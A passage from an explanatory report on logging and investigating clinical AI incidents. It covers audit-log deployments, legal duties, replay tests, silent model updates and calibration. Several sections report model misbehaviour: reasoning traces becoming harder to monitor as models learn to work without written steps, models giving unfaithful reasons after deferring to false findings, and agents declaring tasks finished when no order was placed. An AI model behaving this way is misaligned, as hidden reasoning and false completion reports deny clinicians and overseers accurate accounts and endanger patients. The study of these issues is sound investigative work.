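A hospital or vendor facing a lawsuit also has a motive to edit the log. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a safeguard for AI systems that arrange referrals and discharges. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. They call this tamper evidence, not immutability, because someone with enough access could still cut off the end of the log or replace it. Sending each day's latest fingerprint to an outside body would make either change harder to hide. The system is a proof of concept that no hospital has used in live care.

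### What four deployments revealed

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four tools in three countries.

| Place | What the tool does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns that tetanus is getting worse, using a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reads notes with an LLM to report on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
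| New York | Predicts which patients will miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern tool, BEACON, recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, which produced more than 1,000 records per patient. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

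That was a sensible change, but it meant that the doctor's screen no longer matched the model's output. If a patient collapsed 40 minutes after admission, investigators might find a high risk score in the log and assume that a doctor had ignored a warning. They would need a record of the suppression rule and its start date to know that no one had received a warning.

The log also showed a fault that nobody could have seen at the bedside. BEACON's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so it predicted a lower risk when there were no recent tests. Its developers had looked for this effect before deployment but found only a minor one, because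 their test left out periods when key measurements were missing.

A doctor who saw the risk score falling could reasonably have thought the patient was improving. An investigator with only the score and the model version would probably blame the doctor's judgment or the model's general accuracy. The log also recorded the age of each laboratory result, which points to the real fault.

In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus passed 50%. Such a log cannot help with an omission error, because it has no record of a patient the tool missed. To investigate missing alerts, a hospital also has to log the predictions that did not trigger one, as Bern did.

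The tetanus log did record how clinicians responded. For one patient, a clinician assessing the alerts for the study dismissed or doubted five that came within six hours of the change to the most severe stage. The log also contained 24 false alarms for the same patient and eight alerts that the clinician confirmed. Without those entries, the five responses would look like serious misjudgments. Keeping false alarms in the record alongside missed warnings gives reviewers some protection against hindsight bias.

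In San Diego, the system asked the LLM each question seven times and used the majority answer. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was almost perfect for facts that staff write down plainly, such as pregnancy, and lower for judgments such as whether the patient had severe sepsis (88.4%). Because the log kept all seven answers, an investigator could see whether a wrong answer had a narrow majority or was unanimous, which would provide some of the information a replay does.

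The New York deployment dealt with missed appointments and has less bearing on patient harm, though it shows that logging can work across a large health system. It also revealed that the tool underestimated how many evening patients would miss their appointments, predicting 31.7% when 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the error.

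These results are good evidence that logs reveal patterns across many patients. They are weaker evidence about single incidents, because nobody used the records to investigate harm to a particular patient. The evidence is also limited because none of the four tools read images or advised clinicians in conversation. One of the paper's many contributors works for Epic, which made the New York model.

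Noori and colleagues also describe a case from Clalit Health Services in Israel that shows why investigators need records of a model's inputs as well as its version. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for a blood test that its hospitalisation-risk model used. The model stayed the same, but its input values began to change, and Clalit's monitoring detected the shift within months. The effect on the scores was small because the test had little weight in the model. A similar change to an important input could mislead clinicians without appearing in the version history.

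### What a log cannot show

A log can show that a doctor acted after an alert, but not that the doctor acted because of it. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test, which helps to detect circulatory failure, within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed for themselves that the patients were getting worse.

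Logs also provide little evidence of attention. The viewer can record that "benign" was on the screen, but the radiologist may have been looking at another monitor. Even eye-tracking would not settle this, since readers in the study by Taib and colleagues seem to have looked at some cancers without recognising them.

A log cannot record reasoning that nobody wrote down. A radiologist who noticed a faint shadow and dismissed it as normal tissue would leave the same log entries as one who never noticed it.

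A log may also fail to show who made a decision when a team was involved. Suppose a sepsis alert appears on a ward computer where a nurse has logged in. The nurse phones a junior doctor, who asks a consultant, who decides to wait. The log would contain the nurse's name, although the consultant made the decision. Noori and colleagues note that it is easier to link AI advice to one clinician in an outpatient clinic than on a hospital ward. They also warn that MedLog would not record a clinician's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

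### Recording what the clinician saw and thought

Hospitals could narrow some of these gaps by recording more about the clinician, but each addition has a cost.

The most valuable addition is a first opinion, which the radiologist enters before the tool's result appears. It is the closest an investigator can get to directly observing what that radiologist would have thought of that image without the tool's advice. A hospital could limit the extra reading time by asking for a first opinion on a random one in ten mammograms.

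Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year. A random 10% sample would include about 500 first opinions. If the tool disagreed with 40 of them and the radiologist switched to its answer 30 times, investigators would know that the radiologist usually defers to the tool when they disagree. But the sample would have only a one in ten chance of including the mammogram under investigation. A hospital that already withholds the tool's result until the radiologist commits to an opinion, as a safety measure, gets a complete record of first opinions with no extra work.

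Recording first opinions also increases legal exposure. An entry of "suspicious" that became "benign" 30 seconds later would be strong evidence for a claimant. US legal protection for safety analyses would probably not cover the log, because it would be part of ordinary care. The same entry could help the radiologist show that the tool's advice changed a correct judgment, but a radiologist who fears it will help a claimant might start entering vague opinions.

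Recording display and dwell times takes no extra work from clinicians, because the viewer can log when the advice appeared, how long it stayed on screen and whether anyone opened the earlier images. But a manager could use the same data to rank radiologists by speed or to discipline those who fall behind. Staff might respond by leaving cases open while they do something else, which would make the data useless. Noori and colleagues expect a version of this problem, in which people improve the logged measure instead of the care.

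A hospital could restrict access to individual times until an incident review needs them, and let managers see only department totals. Clinicians should have a say in those rules, and the hospital should publish them before it starts collecting the data.

Many systems already ask clinicians for a reason when they override an alert. The answers can show why clinicians rejected good advice, but they don't help explain commission errors, which happen when a clinician follows wrong advice. The radiologist in the hypothetical case agreed with the tool, so no one would have asked for an explanation. Asking for reasons only after disagreement also makes agreeing quicker. A fairer design would ask for a short reason in a random sample of both agreements and overrides.

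Staff may not answer anyway. In Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians annotated only 1,105 of the 3,406 records, although the study had assigned someone to assess the alerts during the day. Thomas and colleagues found that nobody at Veterans Affairs routinely monitored its existing override data, so collecting more reasons would achieve little unless someone read them.

The patient's privacy matters as much as the clinician's. For an AI scribe, the complete input is a recording of the consultation, and keeping every recording for years would create an archive of private conversations. One compromise is to keep the audio until the patient has had a fair chance to read the note, and then keep only the draft and the signed version, though errors found after that would be harder to investigate.

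Noori and colleagues suggest keeping MedLog outside the legal medical record by storing the outputs in the chart and only pointers in the log. This limits copies of sensitive data. In the United States, it would also put the log outside the records that patients have a legal right to obtain, even though the log may be the only record of which AI version was used. Noori and colleagues want patients to be able to download the history of AI's part in their care, but hospitals would have to choose to give them that access.

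### A sample log for the mammogram

The table shows what a MedLog record for the invented case might contain, with the last two rows added for investigators. All the values are invented. The tool displays "suspicious" for scores of 30 or above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 58213, 09:14 |
| Model instance | Version 4.2, installed six weeks earlier; threshold 30 |
| User identity | Automatic process in the image archive |
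| Target identity | The patient and this examination |
| Inputs | References to four images |
| Internal artifacts | Scores of 24, 11, 6 and 5; heatmap saved |
| Outputs | "Benign" |
| Outcomes | Radiologist signs a "benign" report at 15:42:19; cancer diagnosed 14 months later |
| User feedback | None |
| Display (added) | "Benign" on the radiologist's screen from 15:41:08 to 15:42:19; earlier mammogram not opened |
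| First opinion (added) | None, because the result appeared when the case opened |

The user field contains the name of a process rather than a person because the tool ran six hours before the radiologist opened the case. Without the display row, the report would be the first entry linking the radiologist to the advice.

The record answers some causal questions and leaves others open.

| Question | What the record settles | What stays open |
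|---|---|---|
| Was the tool's output wrong? | The label was "benign", and the score of 24 was fairly close to the threshold | Whether the cancer was visible on the images, which needs a blinded reading |
| Did the update matter? | The new version produced the result | What the previous version would have returned, which needs a replay |
| Did the hospital's settings matter? | A threshold of 20 would have produced "suspicious" | Whether a threshold of 20 would have caused too many false alarms |
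| Did the radiologist see the advice? | It was on the screen for the whole 71 seconds | Whether they read it |
| Did it change the report? | The advice came before the report | What the radiologist would have written without it |
| Why did the model fail? | The heatmap may show that it overlooked the right area | The cause, which the manufacturer would have to investigate |
| Did the error harm the woman? | The length of the delay | How much the delay affected her treatment and prognosis |

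Because the record includes the score, investigators can see that the hospital's own threshold affected the result. They could also use the saved images and screen contents to give blinded readers the same display the radiologist had.

A recorded first opinion would have helped with the hardest question, whether the advice changed the report. If the radiologist had entered "suspicious", seen the tool's answer and then signed "benign", the advice very probably caused the error. If they had entered "benign" first, they missed the cancer before the wrong advice could influence them. The tool would still have failed as a barrier, because correct advice might have made them look again.

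### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record details such as the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match. The maker of a mammogram tool could arguably comply without recording what appeared on the radiologist's screen.

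Article 19 requires manufacturers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for hospitals and requires them to tell the manufacturer immediately about a serious incident. In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

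These logging duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A European hospital that deletes its mammogram logs after six months is therefore not currently breaking the AI Act, though other laws may require it to keep them.

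Some tools may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act will cover a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. A proposed revision of the device regulations would make those regulations the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). It is therefore uncertain exactly what the maker of a mammogram tool will have to log in 2028.

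Article 73 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing it, but the rules that classify medical devices as high-risk do not apply until 2028, so the article probably has little effect on devices before then. Even after that, the 2024 text, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, limits these reports for medical devices to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Harm to a patient's health, such as from a missed cancer, would go through the existing reporting system for devices.

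Article 73 also forbids a manufacturer to alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities, and the EU's device regulations contain a similar rule. Hospitals should take the same care before changing a system. Before restoring the previous version of the mammogram tool, the hospital should save the current version and its settings, or ask the manufacturer to do so.

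### What American law requires

American rules for health records software require an audit log of what people do in the chart, but not a record of each use of an AI model. The privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but it does not specify that the record should include a model's inputs, outputs or version.

ONC proposed removing the audit log criteria from its certification rules, according to its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), kept every privacy and security requirement, the group that includes audit logs, according to an investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). The final rule takes effect at the end of December 2026, with some parts from 1 January 2027.

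The same rule removes a source of information about AI tools. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes included the tool's intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The final rule drops both requirements.

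The attributes described a tool in general, so investigators could not have learned from them what a particular doctor saw on a given night. The attributes could still have shown that the developer knew of a weakness, or that the hospital was using the tool for patients outside its intended group. American hospitals that want this information may now have to require it in their contracts.

### The comparison with flight recorders

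Airliners have carried recorders for decades, and much of the recorders' value comes from regulators specifying what the flight data recorder must store, so that investigators can expect the same basic measurements from every airline. The cockpit voice recorder captures some of the crew's reasoning, because pilots talk to each other as they work. A radiologist usually reads alone and in silence, so the equivalent evidence would have to come from a first opinion recorded before the radiologist sees the AI's output.

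Pilots accept cockpit voice recording partly because the law restricts its use. In the United States, accident investigators may publish relevant parts of the transcript but not the audio. Hospital staff have no comparable protection for logs of how they use AI, which is a good reason to settle the rules on access before expanding the logs.

Recorders also fail if they do not keep data long enough. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and overwrote the event before anyone saved it. Congress passed a law that year requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

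It takes much longer than that to discover a missed cancer. The English test of Google's mammography AI followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening had missed, so a hospital should probably keep its mammogram logs for at least four years. Compact records need little storage. If each took 10 kilobytes, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need about 400 megabytes for four years.

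## Model behaviour that helps or hinders an investigation

Even a hospital that keeps every log for four years may be unable to establish what a model contributed to an incident. Investigators may have to run the model again, judge how far a clinician should have relied on its answer, or find out which facts the answer was based on. Depending on the model, this work can be straightforward or nearly impossible. A hospital can check most of the relevant properties before buying a model.

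### Random variation

An LLM builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing from candidates that it ranks by probability. The temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At 0 the software always picks the most probable candidate, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

Differences in wording between a model's answers to the same question are often harmless. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked small models the same medical questions at a temperature of 0.2. The wording nearly always changed, but the answers scored 0.94 to 0.97 for similarity of meaning, where 1 means the same. These scores are reassuring about an answer's general content but less so about a dose, because "10 mg daily" and "10 mg weekly" differ by one word.

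Variation between runs matters more when the software itself takes actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated health record, such as recording an observation or ordering a referral, and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in every one. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28 the clinical content changed, such as the code for a test, a recorded value or a dose. Even at a temperature of 0.05, it placed orders in 21 tasks, and they differed between runs in 11.

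The benchmark's pass-or-fail grade hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders varied across the five runs but the grade did not, nearly always because the model failed every time in different ways. A replay after an incident may therefore produce a different mistake from the one that harmed the patient, and this difference does not show that the original record is wrong.

Both models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and passed fewer than a third of their runs. Larger models may be steadier, and neither model changed the substance of its orders on a task it passed every time. The experiment shows that such instability exists, but not how common it is in products that hospitals buy.

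Setting the temperature to 0 helps investigators reproduce a model's answer, but only under controlled conditions. On a private machine that handled one request at a time, Bellibatlu and colleagues got the same answer 20 times out of 20 in all 12 tests. When the machine handled other requests at the same time, four of the 12 tests produced more than one answer. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains why answers also vary on a commercial cloud service. Processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and the service sends requests to different hardware. One changed word early in a long answer can then alter everything after it. The service also offered no seed, a number that makes software repeat the same random draws.

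### Version changes

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a hosted model can change while keeping the same name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models in *Silent Updates*, using public documents and ordinary access. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented a name that stays fixed to one snapshot of the model. Only two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a hospital log containing only that name would not identify which release was used.

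None of the nine let outsiders verify that the model answering a request was the one in the company's published safety tests. One person scored them, although a co-author then audited the evidence. The finding is consistent with Dehghantanha and Homayoun's description of a missing link between an output and the version that produced it.

A fixed snapshot is also part of a larger system that includes hidden instructions, safety filters, retrieved documents and rules that route requests. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model may answer differently depending on where the hospital bought access. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests of a model in June and August under the same fixed identifier. One of the measured tendencies had halved by August, while a closely related one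 had not changed. A hospital that tracked only an overall score could easily have missed the change.

| Safeguard | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version name | The model, if the provider keeps its promise | Hidden instructions, filters, hardware and numerical precision |
| Temperature 0 | The choice among candidate words | Rounding on shared machines |
| Fixed seed | The random draws | Rounding, and the model itself after an update |
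| Saved prompt and retrieved documents | What the hospital's software sent | Anything that the provider added afterwards |
| Fingerprint computed from the model's files | The exact files | The settings and filters around them |

The last safeguard already exists at Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate identifies each deployment by such a fingerprint and keeps old deployments available, so an investigator who has the fingerprint can rerun exactly the same files.

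Hospitals can also create their own evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that organisations test every update to a hosted model and block any that fails. Providers can change a model without announcing it, so a hospital could put the same set of clinical questions to its assistant every week and save the answers. After an incident, investigators could check whether the assistant's behaviour had changed around that date, even if the provider had since withdrawn the model.

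This testing may need the provider's permission. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competitive use in terms that could discourage outside testing, so a hospital should secure the right to test in its contract. A withdrawn model sometimes remains available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September, so investigators could have rerun it there for another 143 days, though possibly with different settings.

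Models that keep learning are even harder to investigate, because a version number does not describe what they had learned by a given day. Some update their parameters as they run, and others store notes from earlier conversations. Suppose a doctor tells an assistant in March always to refill medicines as labelled, and in June it recommends a dangerous daily dose of methotrexate. A fresh copy without the stored note might give safe advice every time the case is replayed. Noori and colleagues therefore allow a log to hold a snapshot of the model's memory or internal state at the moment of use.

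Image readers are probably the most stable of the tools hospitals use, provided the hospital controls when updates happen. Clinical assistants built on hosted LLMs can change whenever the model supplier or the assistant's vendor makes an update. Abraham and Bucknall scored model suppliers rather than clinical products, so a hospital has to ask its vendor which model snapshot the product uses and who can change the instructions given to it.

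### Stated confidence

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event it predicts occurs. When a calibrated tool gives women a 1% chance of cancer, about one in 100 of them has it. To measure calibration, a hospital groups past cases by score and compares the predicted chance in each group with the share of patients later found to have cancer.

The tool in the invented case gives scores from 0 to 100, which are not probabilities. Suppose the hospital later follows up 10,000 mammograms read by the new version and finds 70 cancers, distributed as follows.

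| Score | Label on the screen | Mammograms | Cancers | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Benign | 9,000 | 6 | 0.07% |
| 20 to 29 | Benign | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 30 or above | Suspicious | 600 | 60 | 10% |

The woman's image scored 24, so her chance of cancer was about 1%. The average for all the women screened was 0.7%, yet the screen showed "benign". The radiologist could not have known that her risk was above average, because the same label appeared for 9,400 women, of whom only about one in 940 had cancer, so relying on it to some extent was reasonable. If the screen had shown "1%, above average", the display would be a weaker explanation for the quick reading, and investigators would look more closely at the workload and the slow archive.

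The table uses later diagnoses, so investigators should not assume that anyone had these figures on the day. To judge whether the radiologist's trust was reasonable at the time, they need the calibration figures that the manufacturer had published and the hospital had passed on.

Manufacturers may summarise calibration as an average error, which can conceal a serious fault. Suppose the tool had displayed a 0.1% chance of cancer for every image in the middle group, where the correct chance was 1%, and the correct chance for all the others. The error in that group would be 0.9 percentage points, but the group contains only 4% of the images, so the average error would be 0.04 × 0.9, or about 0.04 points. The manufacturer could truthfully report this figure even though the tool had understated 400 women's chance of cancer tenfold.

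A well-calibrated tool can still fail to be useful. If 0.7% of women in a group have cancer, a tool that gave each of them a 0.7% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would find no cancers. A score can also be right on average and wrong for a particular group, as with the intensive care model in Bern, whose risk estimates fell as laboratory results aged. Investigators therefore need performance figures for the version in use and for patients like the one who was harmed.

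An LLM generates the words "I am 90% confident" in the same way as the rest of its answer. These words are informative only if someone has compared many such statements with the facts. There is little public evidence of this kind for marketed clinical tools, but a hospital can ask for a calibration table in its contract or build one from its own follow-up data.

### Links to sources, and declining to answer

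Some tools link each statement to the record entry, guideline or article that supports it. The strictest form of citation is a word-for-word quotation, which an investigator can check by searching the source for the same text.

Models differ widely in how reliably they support clinical claims with verbatim quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), researchers asked LLMs to do this and repeated the exercise three times. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded for 35% to 39% of its claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 56% to 59%, Claude Sonnet 5 for 93% to 95%, and GPT-5 mini for at least 97%. Results varied much more between models than between rounds, so the choice of model affects how much an investigator can check.

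An accurate quotation can still support bad advice. In the methotrexate case, a model could have copied "daily" correctly from the pill bottle and recommended the same dangerous refill. The quotation would have given the doctor a chance to question the label and shown investigators that the model had received the label's text. It would not prove that the label determined the recommendation, since a model can also generate an answer first and then find text to support it.

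US law gives vendors a reason to provide sources, because software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. AI tools that read medical images offer a rougher equivalent, a mark or heatmap that shows a region of the image but does not explain what is wrong there.

Declining to answer when essential data are missing, which researchers call abstention, also helps investigators. If one of the four mammogram views fails to transfer, a tool that displays "examination incomplete" leaves a visible event in the log, whereas a "benign" result would look like any other record.

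A hospital can test whether the tool declines cases that lack necessary information by taking 100 old cases, deleting one necessary item from each, and running both the complete and incomplete versions. It should count how often the tool declines each version, including the complete one, because staff will soon ignore a tool that refuses too much.

Instructions alone do not reliably make a model abstain, as the methotrexate case shows, where the model did not follow its system prompt. Ordinary software is safer for catching simple gaps in the input. A few lines of code can count the mammogram views and stop the tool from running if there are fewer than four.

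### Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, which is a separate question from whether it convinces the clinician.

Many current LLMs write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described reading these traces as a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, and warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) was still encouraging, because if models have difficulty controlling what they write in a trace, they will also have difficulty keeping things out of it.

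The evidence has since become less favourable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that make traces less informative: solving problems without writing the working, and controlling what the working contains. Better initial training and some design changes strengthen the first. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers, and training on text from other models can strengthen the second. The paper describes these abilities as imperfect measures of monitorability but predicts that models' traces will become harder to monitor.

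In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

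Many clinical judgments, such as whether two drugs interact, probably need less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could make one without writing down the step that decided it. These tests did not involve clinical products, and a trace can still be valuable. A misread laboratory value in the trace is a strong lead, but a trace that does not mention the pill bottle is only weak evidence that the bottle had no influence. Investigators should also find out whether they have the original trace or a summary that the product made for display.

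*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Anthropic models on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again, with a brief reason, after being given a false finding. When models abandoned a correct answer, their reasons almost never mentioned any disagreement with the new finding, and most cited the image instead.

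On one chest X-ray, the strongest model first reported a normally curved diaphragm and no sign of overinflated lungs. After reading a false finding, it reported overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm. An investigator who had only the second answer would see a confident reading of the image. The exact proportions of the reasons are uncertain because another LLM classified them and nobody checked its labels by hand, but this does not affect the X-ray example.

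### Testing a stated reason

The controlled replay suggested for the methotrexate label can also test an explanation, if investigators change the input that the explanation cites. In another invented case, an LLM assistant advises a doctor not to order a scan with contrast dye and gives the patient's poor kidney function as the reason. The doctor cancels the scan, and a blood clot goes undetected. The test has three steps:

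1. Restore the original version, settings and inputs, and run the model 100 times. Suppose it advises against the scan 90 times.
2. Change only the kidney result, to a normal value, and run it 100 times more. If it now advises against the scan only 10 times, the stated reason is probably genuine. If it does so 88 times, something else is responsible.
3. Change other inputs that the explanation left out. If the record contains an old note saying "avoid contrast", and deleting it reduces the count to 12, the note was the main influence.

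Investigators need to run the model repeatedly because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that two identical runs of the larger model at a temperature of 0.7 produced different orders 78% of the time on average. One different answer after a change to the input therefore would not prove that the change caused it. One run per input is enough for an image reader that always returns the same score, and investigators can cover the region the heatmap marks to see whether the score changes.

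Like the but-for test, this test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If changing the kidney result and the note one at a time has no effect, investigators should change both. Edits can also make a record implausible, such as a normal kidney result for a patient on dialysis, and the contradiction may affect the model's output. Even without these problems, the test shows how this version of the model tends to behave, which may differ from what happened in the original run.

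Roy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on whole findings. They took models that could call an image-analysis tool and compared their answers when the tool returned a correct finding with their answers when it returned a false one. The weakest model gave the same answer both times in 4 of 20 cases, and the strongest in 16 of 18. The strongest model was therefore mostly ignoring its tool, so a log entry showing that it had consulted the tool would make the tool seem more influential than it was.

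### When one AI system relies on another

The same audit measured how often models gave up a correct answer because of a false finding, presented either as the image-analysis tool's result or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

| Model | Abandoned a correct answer after a false tool result | Abandoned a correct answer after a false statement attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
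| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The stronger models resisted the tool much better but deferred to the supposed radiologist almost as often as the weaker ones did. Doctors in an earlier experiment, by contrast, followed wrong advice to a similar extent whichever source the researchers said it came from.

The word "radiologist" may not explain the difference. The radiologist's statement appeared in the conversation as ordinary text, whereas a model received the tool's finding only if it called the tool, and then in a computer-readable format. Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false result in those. The audit was also a pilot with 20 cases instead of the planned 251, and all four models came from one company.

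The three weaker models made fewer errors when told to check automated findings against the image, getting 9 of 18, 3 of 14 and 0 of 15 wrong. The numbers are too small to be sure that the instruction caused the improvement, and the models' reasons still did not mention the conflict.

Deference of this kind can make one error look like several independent findings. Suppose the mammogram tool in the invented case returns "benign" and a reporting agent drafts the sentence "Review found no sign of cancer". A scheduling agent takes this for a radiologist's conclusion and cancels the woman's follow-up appointment. The record now contains three entries that agree, but only the mammogram tool examined the image. Investigators would have to trace each entry to its origin, which is easier if the log links every step to the previous one.

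In this version of the case, the wrong label led to the cancelled appointment without any clinician deciding whether to follow or override it. Investigators would therefore examine who allowed the scheduling agent to cancel appointments without approval, what evidence supported that decision, and whether anyone reviewed the cancellations.

Investigators can rerun a chain of software to test what caused an error, provided that the versions and inputs survive. They can replace one link at a time, for example by giving the scheduling agent the correct finding, and see what the rest of the chain does. They cannot do the same with a radiologist, who can't read the mammogram afresh once she knows the outcome. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include such a test in their hypothetical case of the financial assistant, where the firm finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's library does not reproduce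 the harmful behaviour by itself. Investigators should also rerun the scheduling agent many times with the wrong finding. If it queries the finding in 60 runs out of 100, its failure to do so on the day was partly chance. If it never does, the hospital has no check at that point.

An agent's account does not prove that an action took place. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, the larger model placed an order on some runs but not on others in 26 tasks. Across those tasks, 72 runs ended without an order, and in 61 of those runs the agent declared the task finished. The models also sent some orders to an address that the record server would have refused, but the test environment reported that the orders had gone through. After an incident involving an agent, investigators should compare its log with the orders and appointments recorded in the hospital's systems.
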